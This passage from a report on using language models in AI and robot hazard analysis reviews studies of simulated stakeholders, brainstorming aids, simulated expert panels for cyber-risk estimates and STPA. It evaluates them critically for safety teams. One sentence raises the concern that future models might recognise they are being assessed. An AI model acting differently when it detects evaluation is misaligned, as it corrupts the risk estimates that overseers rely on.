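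Zhou and colleagues call the advantage significant but report no statistical test, and they give averages without showing how much the teams varied. With so few teams, that variation matters a great deal. If teams with the same starting list typically differed from their average by six risks, a gap of 5.5 would arise by luck about one time in six; if they typically differed by three, about one time in seventy. Publishing the 11 totals would let readers judge which is closer.

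A larger trial with the same design would still leave some questions open. Nobody rated the quality of the teams' risks, and the extra ones all came from the outer rings, where the chain of consequences is most speculative. Every team started with a list, so the trial can't show whether either list was better than none. The lists also differed in style. The practitioners' items included "Possibilities of scams", while the system's were mostly full sentences about what could happen to somebody, such as a user misunderstanding advice and taking medicine incorrectly. Sentences like these make it easier to ask "what happens next?", so rewriting the practitioners' list in the same style might have narrowed the gap.

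### Help that waits until people ask

The 244 practitioner risks came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) asked in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* when in a session a model is useful. The first version of their tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, posted its own ideas on the team's online whiteboard every five to seven minutes. Participants found this intrusive, and one called it "patronising". The final version gave hints, refined ideas, grouped sticky notes or looked up real incidents only when asked.

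Govers and colleagues tested the final version in ten workshops with 54 participants. Six workshops were about a companion chatbot and used each of three methods once with the tool and once without. The methods were the Futures Wheel, free brainstorming, and empathy mapping, in which a team imagines what a particular person sees, hears, thinks and feels. The other four workshops, about a medical system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant, left out free brainstorming. Five annotators, from a pool of 90 people who worked in law or AI engineering, rated each idea.

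| | Chatbot, with tool | Chatbot, without | Kidney system, with tool | Kidney system, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits listed | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks listed | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Remedies listed | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Plausibility of risks (out of 5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Specificity of risks to the product (out of 3) | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
| Novelty of risks (out of 3) | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

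Govers and colleagues report that teams working on the chatbot produced 48% more ideas with the tool. About half of the extra ideas were benefits, which a hazard workshop doesn't need. The number of risks rose by 20% for the chatbot and 10% for the kidney system. For the chatbot, the risks were also somewhat more plausible and severe, but no more novel. For the kidney system, the clearest gains with the tool were risks more specific to the product and remedies that the annotators thought more effective. However, an annotator without medical training might not recognise an original kidney risk.

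The significance tests compare ratings of individual ideas, but there were only six chatbot workshops, three with the tool and three without. One unusually good group could account for much of the difference.

Govers and colleagues also found that the risks people identified were more often systemic and long-term, while the tool's were mostly about what the AI model could or couldn't do. Zhou and colleagues designed their simulated stakeholders to overcome this kind of narrowness, and the improvement from adding roles suggests that the wording of the request matters a lot.

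Whether the model should help early or late remains largely untested. The researchers let teams choose when to use the tool instead of assigning some to use it early and others late. Most teams preferred to think of their own ideas first and turn to the tool when they were stuck or running out of time, and fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from it. One participant worried that early suggestions would steer the group away from ideas it might otherwise have had. Another described a drawback of late use, saying that members became "less critical of what the tool said" under time pressure. The resulting advice, to offer only hints at first and suggestions later, is based on what participants preferred. It agrees with the experiments on silent writing, and with the redesigned card workshop in which people sketch their own ideas before they see a list.

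Participants in the chatbot workshops that used the tool also felt less anxious afterwards, more confident about assessing risk, and more comfortable recommending the chatbot to a friend. Govers and colleagues present this as a benefit, and calmer people may well think better. But supporters of the premortem value it for making people less confident in a plan, so a safety team should be uneasy if participants list more risks and still leave happier with the product.

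The two studies also share data, so they can't confirm each other. Zhou and colleagues describe the practitioners' eight workshops as starting from a blank slate. But Govers and colleagues seem to have run at most six chatbot workshops without some version of their tool, so a few of the practitioners' risks may have come from a language model.

### Simulated expert panels

Models can also stand in for the experts who put probabilities on scenarios. Murray and colleagues supplemented their human experts with a "simulated Delphi" in their December 2025 method for estimating cyber risk. They gave a model five detailed profiles, one of them a "red team operator" who leads practice attacks on large companies. Under each profile, the model analyses what a hypothetical AI system could do if it could solve a given test task. It then estimates the chance that an attacker with that system would succeed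 at one step, and checks whether the estimate is overconfident or underconfident. The analyst averages the five answers.

The name overstates what the panel does, because the simulated experts never see one another's answers or revise their own. The panel also only supplies numbers for steps that people have already written down, so it adds no scenarios to the list.

In tests, the simulated estimates rose with the difficulty of the task, changed sensibly when the researchers altered the attackers or defenders, and agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts. Estimates based on two different benchmarks for similar skills differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This shows that the panel is consistent, but its estimates could still be wrong.

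Jackson and colleagues set out the main doubts. Nobody has checked the estimates against what happened, and the human standard is also uncertain because the human groups disagreed with each other. Earlier research found that models favour well-documented subjects and that different models give different answers. Using a language model to judge the danger of language models is also circular, and this problem could get worse if future models recognise that they are taking part in an assessment. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more. But because human experts are in short supply, participants in the workshop behind the paper strongly wanted to know whether simulated ones could work.

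Five profiles of one model are also a poor substitute for five people, because they share even more of their training than the geotechnical engineers who all misjudged the embankment.

The circularity mostly disappears for the cloakroom, since a robot swarm is not a language model. An analyst could also score the simulated panel on Cooke's seed questions, like any other expert. Questions with unpublished answers would be best, because the model can't have read the answers.

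### Models doing HAZOP or STPA

Systematic hazard analysis looks easier for a model than brainstorming. Once somebody has drawn the control structure, an analyst has to ask the same four questions about every command, and a model can do this repetitive work without getting bored.

In 2023, Yi Qi, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues compared ChatGPT with human experts on STPA for a car's automatic emergency brake and for a system that manages electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT was too unreliable to use without people, but that it might outperform human experts if the analysts designed the collaboration carefully. Much stronger models have since replaced the one they used, so their finding about using ChatGPT without people may be out of date. A larger question is whether a model can notice what the diagram leaves out, not just fill in a table, and a comparison that gives the model and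 the experts the same diagram cannot answer it.

Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang (2025), in *AIC-Based Unforeseen Emergent Scenarios (Black Swan Events) Discovery Method for Autonomous Systems*, address what the diagram omits. In their method, named for appreciation, influence and control (AIC), designers distinguish between what a system controls, what it can only influence, and what it can only take into account. They then change the type or direction of these relationships, step by step, to look for situations that nobody foresaw. In the cloakroom, the robots control their wheels, influence where guests walk, and can only take the fire alarm into account, so an analyst who worked through all three categories would have to include the alarm. According to the abstract, the method produces a list of unforeseen scenarios, but the abstract doesn't give the number that human analysts had missed.

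A fair trial would give several human teams and a model the same written description of a system, with no diagram, and have judges match the results without knowing who produced them. The system should have been running for a year, with its incident log kept private so that the model can't have learned from it. The judges could then count the real incidents that each side predicted, which would be more useful than asking which list looked better.

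### What carries over to robots

The workshop trials covered a chatbot and a kidney-allocation system, but no robots or vehicles, so their gains in novelty and percentages should not be applied to a cloakroom. A language model can draw on a lot of writing about how chatbots affect lonely users, but very little about twenty robots carrying coats, so the cloakroom is probably closer to the kidney system, where the tool added only a few risks.

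Language models might help with the hardest step in STPA, which was thinking of a ferry when the diagram showed only a parked car. A model trained on text about ferries might make that connection sooner than a tired engineer. But it would still lack local information, such as the fact that the cleaner at this venue moves the containers every night.

The safest time to use a language model is before the workshop, when a facilitator could have it list everyone the swarm affects and then phone those who haven't been invited. This could bring in real people the facilitator had overlooked, and a bad suggestion would waste only a few minutes. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend using the simulation to justify the cost of recruiting people with relevant experience. They also warn companies not to give its output to regulators or auditors as a substitute for evidence from the people affected.

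The model's scenarios belong in the workshop's 14:50 session, after both teams have written and read out their own. They should go on the separate list with the scenarios prompted by failure patterns and guide words, each marked with its source so the company can see later which sources led to requirements.

A model should not replace one of the two teams. Suppose the company ran the same model twice and got two lists of 40 hazards, with 36 in common. The overlap formula would give a total of 40 × 40 / 36, or about 44, which is how many hazards the two lists already contain together. The company would conclude that it had missed nothing, when the lists overlapped because they came from the same model.
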